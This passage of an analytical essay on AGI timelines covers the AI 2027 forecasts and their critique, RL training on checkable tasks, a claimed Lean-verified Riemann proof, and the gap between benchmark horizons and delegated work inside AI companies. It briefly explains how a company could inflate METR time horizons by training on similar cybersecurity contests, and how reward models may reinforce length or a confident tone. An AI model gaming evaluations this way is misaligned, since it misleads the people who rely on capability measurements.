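where *D* is the length of the first doubling. If the first takes 3.6 months, the next takes 3.2 and the one after that 2.9. The 8 doublings take about 20 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028 instead of early 2029. However many doublings there are, they never add up to more than 36 months, and at that point the horizon becomes infinite.

There is a reasonable argument for an infinite horizon. An AI that was at least as good as skilled people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon on METR's measure, so if one is ever built, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point beforehand. Going from one month to two also plausibly requires fewer new skills than going from one hour to two, since someone who can plan and correct a month of work can probably manage a second month. Neither argument shows that the acceleration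 has already begun, or that 10% is the right figure.

Both methods also allowed for AI speeding up research before it could fully automate coding. A milestone four years away at the old pace takes 28 months at a constant 1.7 times that pace, but only 17 months if the pace starts there and doubles every year. This adjustment could count the same help twice, because METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months may already include any help AI gave in building the latest models.

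### titotal's critique and the rebuilt model

In 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of these models. One of his main objections was that the authors had assumed the faster-than-exponential curve instead of deriving it from data. He argued that the conceptual case for some acceleration did not justify that particular curve. Another main objection was that the forecast hardly depended on how good AI currently was when such a curve was used.

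The curve above shows what he meant. Suppose the 80% horizon of today's best models were a thousandth as long, 29 seconds instead of 8 hours, and the first doubling still took 3.6 months. Under steady exponential growth, they would reach a horizon of one work-year three years later than the real models would. Under the accelerating curve, they would reach it only ten months later. The assumed shape of the curve therefore mostly determines the forecast date, and the models' current horizon has little effect on it.

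Eli Lifland, who led the work on the supplement, accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to make several changes to the write-up, though he disagreed with titotal on broader questions of method. He and his co-authors have also pointed out that they had mostly finished *AI 2027* before METR published its chart, so the chart can't have produced their dates. This is a fair answer to the claim that they simply extended METR's line, but it also means their beliefs about the date came before much of the evidence people now use to defend it.

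At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the supplement's methods with a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). Progress in this model depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an automated coder would need, and the model estimates the effective compute required from the past relationship between horizon and effective compute. It then simulates how quickly companies reach that amount as they buy chips and improve their algorithms, with AI doing more and more of the research. If companies buy chips more slowly, the predicted date moves later, which doesn't happen when a forecaster extends the horizon trend over calendar time.

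The group's median for full coding automation was roughly three to five years later in the new model than in the April 2025 model. The authors attributed this mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research. They deserve credit for publishing a change that made their best-known work look premature. But because the revision came mostly from rebuilding the model, it supports titotal's complaint that the data had done little to determine the date.

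### Why the scenario was set in 2027

The authors confirmed in a November 2025 note that 2027 was their mode for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing and 2028 by the time they finished. In the discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the authors says that most of their modes were around 2027 or 2028.

The mode comes before the median because this kind of forecast has a long tail of late dates. AGI could not have arrived before April 2025, but it could arrive decades later. The forecast also multiplies several uncertain quantities together. If a target is 8 doublings away and the doubling time could be 3, 6 or 12 months, the wait is 24, 48 or 96 months. The slowest case is four years later than the middle one, while the fastest is only two years earlier.

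Writing a forecast as a story can make the predicted date even earlier. *AI 2027* was written one period at a time, each following from the last. In the same discussion, a commenter points out that if a writer chooses the most likely next event at every step, the story tends to end sooner than even the most likely total time. Suppose AGI requires three steps, and each has a 50% chance of taking 6 months, a 25% chance of taking 12 and a 25% chance of taking 24. A story in which every step takes its most likely time ends after 18 months. That has a one in eight chance of happening, and the most likely total is 36 months.

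### How the authors' dates moved

The group's forecasts moved later over the winter of 2025/26 and then earlier again. The milestones also changed, so the rows in this table can't all be plotted as a single series.

| When | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: mode 2027; Kokotajlo's median 2028, other authors' later | Kokotajlo's median had moved back a year during the writing |
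| Winter 2025/26 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | The rebuilt model, especially its treatment of AI's help with research |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding agents; a lower required horizon |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; for SAR, Kokotajlo gave 50% before 2029 and Lifland's median was about 2030 | New methods that use coding speed-up and revenue |
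| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027; TED-AI 35–65% before 2028 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Newspapers often confused the milestones when reporting the winter revision. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, relaying the Guardian, distinguished them, giving the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. But 一色's headline, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?"), presented the model's date for an automated coder as a date for AGI. The article also attributed the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips, whereas the AI Futures Project said the main cause was its new treatment of automated research. On 27 January 2026 the group published a post to correct common misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

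The April revision relied much more on new evidence. METR's horizons had kept growing quickly, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. The group also judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The scenario has coding automated about two years after publication. At 65% of that speed, it would take about three years, which gives 2028. The lower required horizon was a change of judgement that moved the date in the same direction as the evidence.

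In August the group added a method that doesn't need a required horizon. It uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method tracks uplift minus 1, which the group assumed doubles every five months. The group set the threshold for the automated coder at an uplift of 20. If engineers now work twice as fast as they would without AI, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If they work three times as fast, it takes 16 months. The group prefers this method to time horizons because it concerns real work inside AI companies. But it still assumes exponential growth, and uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast the same engineers would have worked without AI.

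### The November 2026 update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's best guess was that the pace of progress had doubled, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (Two to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7.) In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't provide that much help until five months later. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments, so progress speeds up by less than the staff do.

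They then estimated a date for SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in staff productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks | July or December 2027 |
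| Apply a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

None of these methods directly extends the trend in METR's time horizons to a target length. The chart that did most to popularise the case for 2027 now plays a small part in the best-known forecast for that year. As a result, weaknesses in the horizon measure affect the forecast less, but the group relies much more on evidence from inside one company.

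The close agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several methods use Anthropic's own figures or METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. An error in either would move several dates together. If the overall speed-up were 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, and AI's share stayed the same, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times instead of 1.7.

The February 2027 date deserves particular caution. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations, each with different values for the quantities the authors are unsure of. To get this date, the authors discarded every run that did not match the new estimate. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of runs had shown such a large speed-up in progress by November 2026. The date therefore comes from combinations of values that the authors had considered very unlikely three months earlier. Updating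 on a surprise is right if the model is basically sound, but a surprise that large may also mean that the model is wrong. When the authors also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later because progress in the remaining runs was accelerating less steeply.

Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because of the urgency and may have made modelling errors, though they think it very unlikely that these undermine the main conclusions. They also looked into why their model did not predict the acceleration, but found no firm answer. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, thinks people should have revised their forecasts months sooner, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. He agrees with the direction of the update but warns that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

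## Why coding, mathematics and data analysis advance first

Most of the trends behind forecasts of AGI by 2027 concern work that a program can check. In its November tests, METR found exponential growth on such work and much weaker results on tasks that require judgement. Much of the difference comes from how companies train their models.

### Training on answers that a program can check

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Companies then train it further with reinforcement learning. On a problem with a checkable answer, one round goes roughly like this:

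1. The model attempts the problem several times. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program scores each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for that problem. It then adjusts the model so that attempts that beat the average become more likely and the others less likely.

In a simple version of the method, the direction and size of the adjustment for attempt *i* depend on

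$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

where *r* is an attempt's score and *G* is the number of attempts. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and passes twice. The average score is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution, and it can end up using methods that no person taught it.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds half the time will almost always produce both passes and failures, but one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will do so less than 1% of the time. Training therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve occasionally, and companies need a very large supply of them.

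Companies also need a fast way to score a model's attempts. Eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems produce 80,000 results. A program might score each one in a few seconds, but an expert who took half an hour on each would need 40,000 hours, or 20 working years. If the task were to choose a research direction, even the expert might not know for months whether the choice was good. Companies can have another AI model do the scoring, but then they reinforce whatever that model scores highly, which may be length or a confident tone.

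Code, calculations and proofs suit this kind of training very well because a program can run code against tests, compare a calculation with the known answer, and check each step of a proof in a formal language. These checks aren't equally strict. Wrong reasoning sometimes gives the right number, and code can pass every test and still be too messy to maintain. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists software quality among the things OpenAI's agents still struggle with.

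By October 2025, companies were using reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of every major general-purpose model, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They reported striking gains where answers are easy to verify. In less than a year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and physics, the best score rose from 75% to 85%. Most of this improvement did not require larger training runs. The gains extended well beyond coding and mathematics, but only to questions that already had an agreed answer.

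### Why benchmarks favour the same tasks

People who build benchmarks want much the same things as people who build training problems: a clear task, a quick score and plenty of examples. Naam calls the result a selection bias. Benchmarks contain a lot of the work that training improves most, so they can overstate progress on a job as a whole. Here is an invented example:

| Success rate | Before training | After training |
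|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks | 40% | 90% |
| Judgement tasks | 20% | 30% |
| Benchmark in which 95% of tasks are checkable | 39% | 87% |
| Job in which 40% of tasks are checkable | 28% | 54% |

The benchmark score rises by 48 points and success at the job by only 26, though nobody has cheated and every figure is accurate.

Benchmark developers also choose how hard the tasks are. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says that it, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. Tasks that AI won't be able to do for another decade are therefore less likely to be included. Some of the rapid improvement on any new benchmark comes from this choice.

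A company could also aim its training at a benchmark without seeing the answers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that public documents describe the topics of many of METR's tasks. Several of the longer tasks were cybersecurity contests, so a company could lengthen its model's measured time horizon by training it on other such contests. This doesn't show that any company has done so.

There is some direct evidence that progress has been uneven. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all based mainly on programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

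However, AI doesn't always advance early on tasks that a program can check. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at interpreting images. A program can often check whether an agent filled in a form correctly, but if the agent misreads the screen and nearly always fails, training has very few successes to reinforce.

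### Mathematics in 2026

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that take experts hours or days, the best score was about 10% at the start of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. It was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

FrontierMath's problems have known answers. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new insights, but he now thinks he was wrong. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. As of late October nobody had formally validated the solution, and Todd wrote that validation could take several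 years.

Todd also writes that AI had solved hundreds more important open problems by October. The Economist article he links to presents this as OpenAI's own claim, so the number needs independent confirmation.

The most thoroughly checked result of the year came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, another of the Millennium problems. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. He said that a printed proof would be far too long for any human to check (Hindustan Times,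 *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

A day later the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, declared full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis, so it means what mathematicians mean by it.
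- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement and not some easier one.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs of their own that they cannot accept a false one.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code does not simply assume what it is meant to prove. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) ("Lean community certifies proof of the Riemann Hypothesis") describes his checks and adds that the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing does not indicate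 doubt about the proof.

Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Lean can verify that an argument is correct but can't identify which parts are interesting, so mathematicians still have to work out what the new ideas are and explain them to one another.

This result is strong evidence against the claim that AI can only solve problems whose answers people already know, but weaker evidence that AI can do mathematics without direction. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* ("Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis completed jointly with Claude") summarises Alpöge's account, in which he set the direction of the research. Work began in earnest on 6 October, and they tried several approaches before the breakthrough on 15 November. By his account, Claude contributed important ideas for combining existing techniques,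 including some from outside Alpöge's field that he does not yet fully understand. He wrote in his note that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis exactly in 1859, mathematicians agree that it matters, and a program can check a proposed proof. Hassabis's test for AGI lacks these advantages. It would require a system that knew only the physics of 1911 to notice that the theory of gravity was flawed and find the right concepts for a new one, with no program to check its progress.

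### Data analysis

Data analysis combines work that a program can check with decisions that have no reference answer. Suppose a chain of shops raises prices in half its branches and wants to know whether this drove customers away. In those branches, the share of customers who leave each month rises from 4% to 6%. A program can check whether an AI correctly calculates this increase as 2 percentage points.

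But the same share also rose from 4% to 6% in the branches that kept their old prices, so the price rise had no visible effect. An analyst who never looked at those branches would give the company bad advice even with every calculation correct. The analyst has to decide which branches to compare, whether the two groups were similar to begin with, and whether the records are good enough to use. A benchmark question can specify all of this, but then it no longer tests whether the AI would have thought of it.

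If an AI chooses a sound method 60% of the time and then does the calculations correctly 95% of the time, 57% of its analyses are right. Perfect calculation would raise that only to 60%. Once the calculations are nearly always right, almost all further progress has to come from choosing sound methods more often.

Epoch AI did not find the acceleration it saw elsewhere on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets. The models had no access to external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that setup. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison, so it could easily have missed a change. TechRadar reports that agents inside OpenAI succeeded at an estimated 58% of analytical assignments between August and October 2026. They still struggled with research judgement and planning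 experiments. The 58% average doesn't show how often an employee had already chosen the question and the method.

A METR experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to separating ideas from execution. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Anyone can measure the result, but competitors have to decide what to try. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR started six AI models from an already highly optimised record, with up to $10,000 for each run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so $10,000 of human effort would buy roughly 4%.

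The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress until careful checking showed that their gains were random noise. Even a clear numerical score can mislead someone who doesn't repeat the measurement. All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, which may do better.

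### Tests of judgement

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that no program could score. In one, AI models had to design new evaluations of AI, the kind of test that METR produces. This task is a fair sample of research judgement because the designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring and foresee how a model might pass without having it. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review article.

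Still, the designs have improved. METR rates those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can just about reach METR's standard without being one that its staff would want to use. The improvement is substantial for one year, but nobody can use verbal grades to calculate a doubling time or when the designs will be good.

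In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The quality of an argument has no answer key, so a score can only be compared with people's judgements, and thoughtful people often disagree. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

### Narrow skill or a lag

These results have two competing explanations. Sceptics think companies have made their models better at checkable tasks and not much else. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that METR's chart covers software development and is not evidence about general intelligence. He thinks much of the recent progress probably came from added tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify results, and less from the models themselves. He also notes that Claude Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader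 measure. *METR Time Horizons* credits the build-up of reinforcement learning with raising the growth of time horizons from about threefold a year before 2024 to tenfold. The slowdown it predicted therefore fits the sceptics' view.

If the sceptics are right, each new kind of work needs its own supply of problems and a way of scoring the answers. AI would advance quickly wherever a company could provide both and slowly elsewhere, and AGI by 2027 would be very unlikely. Marcus's point about tools matters less for a forecast, because an AI that needs a code interpreter to do a job can still do it when given one.

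People who expect AGI soon think general ability will close the gap between these three fields and other work. In their favour, the designs METR collected improved within a year, even though nobody can score such designs automatically. The Riemann proof also involved choosing and combining techniques from different areas, which is a kind of judgement, even if a program checked the outcome. Companies can also make some judgements checkable. For example, a model could predict which of two small experiments will give the better result, and running both would show within hours whether it was right. This would be much harder for a research direction that takes a year to produce results.

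AI has also improved at judgement tasks, so the evidence fits a lag behind software better than it fits purely narrow skill. That lag could be long, as METR's figures for using a computer by sight illustrate. If horizons there are 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and double just as fast, every 3.6 months, they are 19 to 24 months behind. If judgement lagged by the same amount, AI would handle week-long judgement tasks between April and September 2028 as well as it handled week-long software tasks in September 2026. If judgement improved only half as fast as software skills, the gap would keep growing.

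## How test results compare with work delegated inside companies

Forecasters who start from benchmarks must judge how much of the measured ability carries over to work people need done. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting, and describes some odd attempts to measure it, including a real café and shop with AI managers.

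OpenAI and Google have recently begun to publish how often agents succeed at tasks that the companies' own researchers give them, which is a more direct measure. These tasks come from AI research, so the results can't show how an agent would do in a hospital or a law firm. But AI research is the work AI would have to take over for AGI to arrive in 2027.

### What OpenAI's agents complete

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often agents completed research tasks on their own:

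| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded at four-to-eight-hour tasks more often than they had at tasks half as long in March. So the length of task that agents could complete at these fairly low success rates more than doubled in seven months.

OpenAI described its method when it published an earlier set of figures in September. It used an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions, grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need, and counted successes only among tasks whose outcomes it could determine. It left out any point on its chart of success over time that had fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated the method for November, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be joined into one series.

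The human times in both sets are estimates, unlike most of METR's times for shorter tasks. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably also removes many tasks that require judgement. Lee notes that people at work may disagree about whether a finished task was done well. TechRadar reports that assignments that appear complete can contain mistakes that take a person substantial work to correct. If the classifier misses some of these mistakes, the true success rates are lower.

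Success varied widely with the kind of work. Most of the figures below come from OpenAI's own summary. Those for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own").

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
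| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models | 25% |

Surprisingly, inference code comes last, even though a program can check whether it works and how fast it runs. The code may have to fit into a large system that only a few employees understand, or the tasks may be longer. The published rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

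Some evidence from outside the classifier supports the high score for technical questions. OpenAI's September post describes several teams that held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours.

### How the choice of tasks affects the figures

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as the agents do. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from these changing choices. If researchers have learned which tasks suit an agent and keep the rest for themselves, the success rate rises even if the model hasn't changed.

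An agent's overall success rate can also fall as the agent improves, if people start giving it harder tasks. OpenAI wrote in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks than before. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, and half of the tasks it gets are routine. Its overall success rate is 50%. A better agent succeeds at 90% and 30%, but researchers trust it more, so only a quarter of its tasks are routine. Its overall success rate is 45%.

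Grouping tasks by human time removes only some of this effect, because tasks that take a person three hours can still differ a lot in difficulty. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell the direction of the bias. OpenAI could find out by giving each new model the same sample of old delegated tasks.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam estimates that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time, known as their time horizon, is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model in the autumn. He estimates that METR's benchmark would give current models a time horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's, or roughly 9 hours and 6 hours. He puts the overestimate in the original *AI 2027* scenario at more than a hundredfold.

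Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety and security report, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although the company was automating some components with people still involved.

Naam's figure for OpenAI already allows for tasks that a person would also have failed. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and sometimes the tools an agent depends on break. Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to account for this, and he says the uncertainty in this correction doesn't change his conclusions much.

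His benchmark figures are estimates, because METR has not published 80% horizons he could use for the newest models. He relies on a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the rule is off by five points for today's models, the gap is half or twice as large. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, so there is a gap even without the rule of thumb, though its size is uncertain.

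Much of the 33-fold gap may arise because specialists work faster than METR's testers, by Naam's estimate up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might then take a tester 160, which would shrink the gap to about 3-fold. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and applying that ratio instead would leave a gap of between 2-fold and 7-fold.

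This correction applies only if OpenAI's time estimates refer to its own experienced staff. If the classifier estimated the time for a generic programmer, the two scales are already similar and most of the gap needs another explanation. OpenAI's September post refers only to the time "a human would take", without specifying what kind of worker.

Even if expertise explains the whole gap, a forecaster can't ignore it, because an AI company needs agents that can replace its own researchers, who are the fast experts. But a forecaster may have allowed for this already. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* recognized that benchmark times might differ greatly from real ones. A forecaster who requires a benchmark horizon of a whole work-year before counting coding as automated presumably chose such a long one partly because real work is harder. Adding a further delay for the same gap would count it twice.

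### What a gap costs in time

A 33-fold gap between the benchmark and real work is about five doublings in task length. If the gap stays fixed and each doubling takes 3.6 months, agents would reach any given task length in real work 18 months after reaching it on the benchmark. For Google's 41-fold gap, the delay would be 19 months. A forecast of early 2028 would move to mid-2029, which is a big change for anyone planning around 2027 but does not alter the general picture.

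It is much worse for the forecast if real work also improves more slowly. Let *G* be today's gap, *D* the doubling time on the benchmark and *D′* the doubling time in real work. The delay in reaching a target *H*, when the benchmark horizon today is *H*₀, is

$$D'\log_2 G + (D'-D)\log_2\frac{H}{H_0}$$

If the horizons in real work and on the benchmark double equally fast, the last term is zero and the delay doesn't depend on the target. Otherwise, the delay grows with each further doubling needed to reach the target. The table starts from an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in real work and 8.8 hours on the benchmark, where the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

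| Doubling time in real work | Wait for a work-month (167 hours) | Delay behind the benchmark | Wait for a work-year (2,000 hours) | Delay behind the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 33 months | 18 months | 46 months | 18 months |
| 5 months | 46 months | 31 months | 64 months | 36 months |
| 7 months | 65 months | 50 months | 90 months | 62 months |

If the length of tasks AI can complete in real work doubled every seven months, the gap between test results and real work would grow from 33-fold to about 100-fold within a year. AI would complete tasks that take a person a month in 2032 and tasks that take a year in 2034. The growth rate in real work therefore matters more than the 33-fold gap.

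### How fast real work is improving

OpenAI's headline numbers allow a rough check of Naam's claim that the company's 80% horizon fell further behind the benchmark between June and October. The calculation below treats each band as a single task length (about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours) and fits the type of curve METR uses to each month's two success rates. The second row leaves out 15% of delegated tasks at every length, on the assumption that these are impossible or fail because of broken tools.

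| Assumption | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates as published | 51 min to 2 h 13 min | 5 months | 13 to 16 min | 19 months |
| 15% of tasks impossible | 65 min to 3 h 31 min | 4 months | 17 to 34 min | 7 months |

Judging by the published rates, Naam seems to be right about 80% success and wrong about 50%. The length of tasks that agents complete half the time doubled about as fast as it has on METR's benchmark since 2023, while the length of tasks they complete 80% of the time barely grew. At 19 months per doubling, agents would need more than 14 years to reach 80% success on real tasks that take a work-month.

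The 19-month doubling time depends heavily on failures that may have nothing to do with ability. If 15% of tasks are impossible, no agent can succeed more than 85% of the time, and reaching 80% means succeeding at 94% of the possible ones. Excluding the impossible tasks would cut the doubling time to 7 months. The 15% is an assumption, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the real number.

The calculation is also very sensitive to small errors. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 31% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon calculated from the published rates would rise from 16 minutes to 32, because the curve would be steeper and so predict more successes on short tasks. Naam's finding deserves more weight than this reconstruction, because OpenAI's charts give monthly success rates for several task lengths, and results on short tasks directly affect the 80% horizon. Still, four months of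 data on a changing mix of tasks is little evidence for a growth rate, and the 50% figures suggest the opposite of what he found.

Which success rate matters depends on how people use the agent. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, an agent completes it 46% of the time, and checking the result takes 20 minutes. The researcher always spends 20 minutes checking, and has to do the whole task in the 54% of cases where the agent fails. This takes 117 minutes on average instead of 180, a saving of 35%. Delegation saves time unless checking takes longer than 83 minutes, as it might if the mistakes are hard to find.

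Agents with a real 80% horizon of 16 minutes can therefore still speed up a company's research, so METR's estimate for Anthropic and Naam's numbers can both be right. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* puts them on opposite sides of one debate, but an agent can help a researcher without being close to able to replace her. The 80% horizon seems the better guide to replacement, and perhaps even an 80% success rate is too low a standard.

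### From more code to more software

The best evidence from outside the AI companies is about programmers. It shows that the gains from AI are larger in the code written than in the software people use.

Some of the loss happens when a person reviews the code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026, METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human work that their projects had accepted. Some of the rejected code was of poor quality or broke something else, and some did not solve the problem properly. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to the reviewers. More capable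 agents, or the same agents with a second attempt, would presumably have more of their solutions accepted.

METR's best-known productivity study is now mainly of historical interest. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%.

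METR began a larger version of the study with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for half of their tasks. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR decided to redesign the experiment. The original slowdown is weak evidence about agents in late 2026, but nobody has run an equally clean trial since. Developers in the original study also misjudged how AI affected their speed, which is still a reason to treat surveys with caution.

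That warning applies to OpenAI, which asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Infobae reports that in another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. These are striking answers from people who use the agents every day, but they are opinions about a hypothetical trade. Developers in METR's study were wrong even about the direction of an effect they had just experienced.

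Writing code faster doesn't produce finished software at the same rate. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Part of this could be simple arithmetic. If a fraction *s* of the work becomes *k* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

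$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

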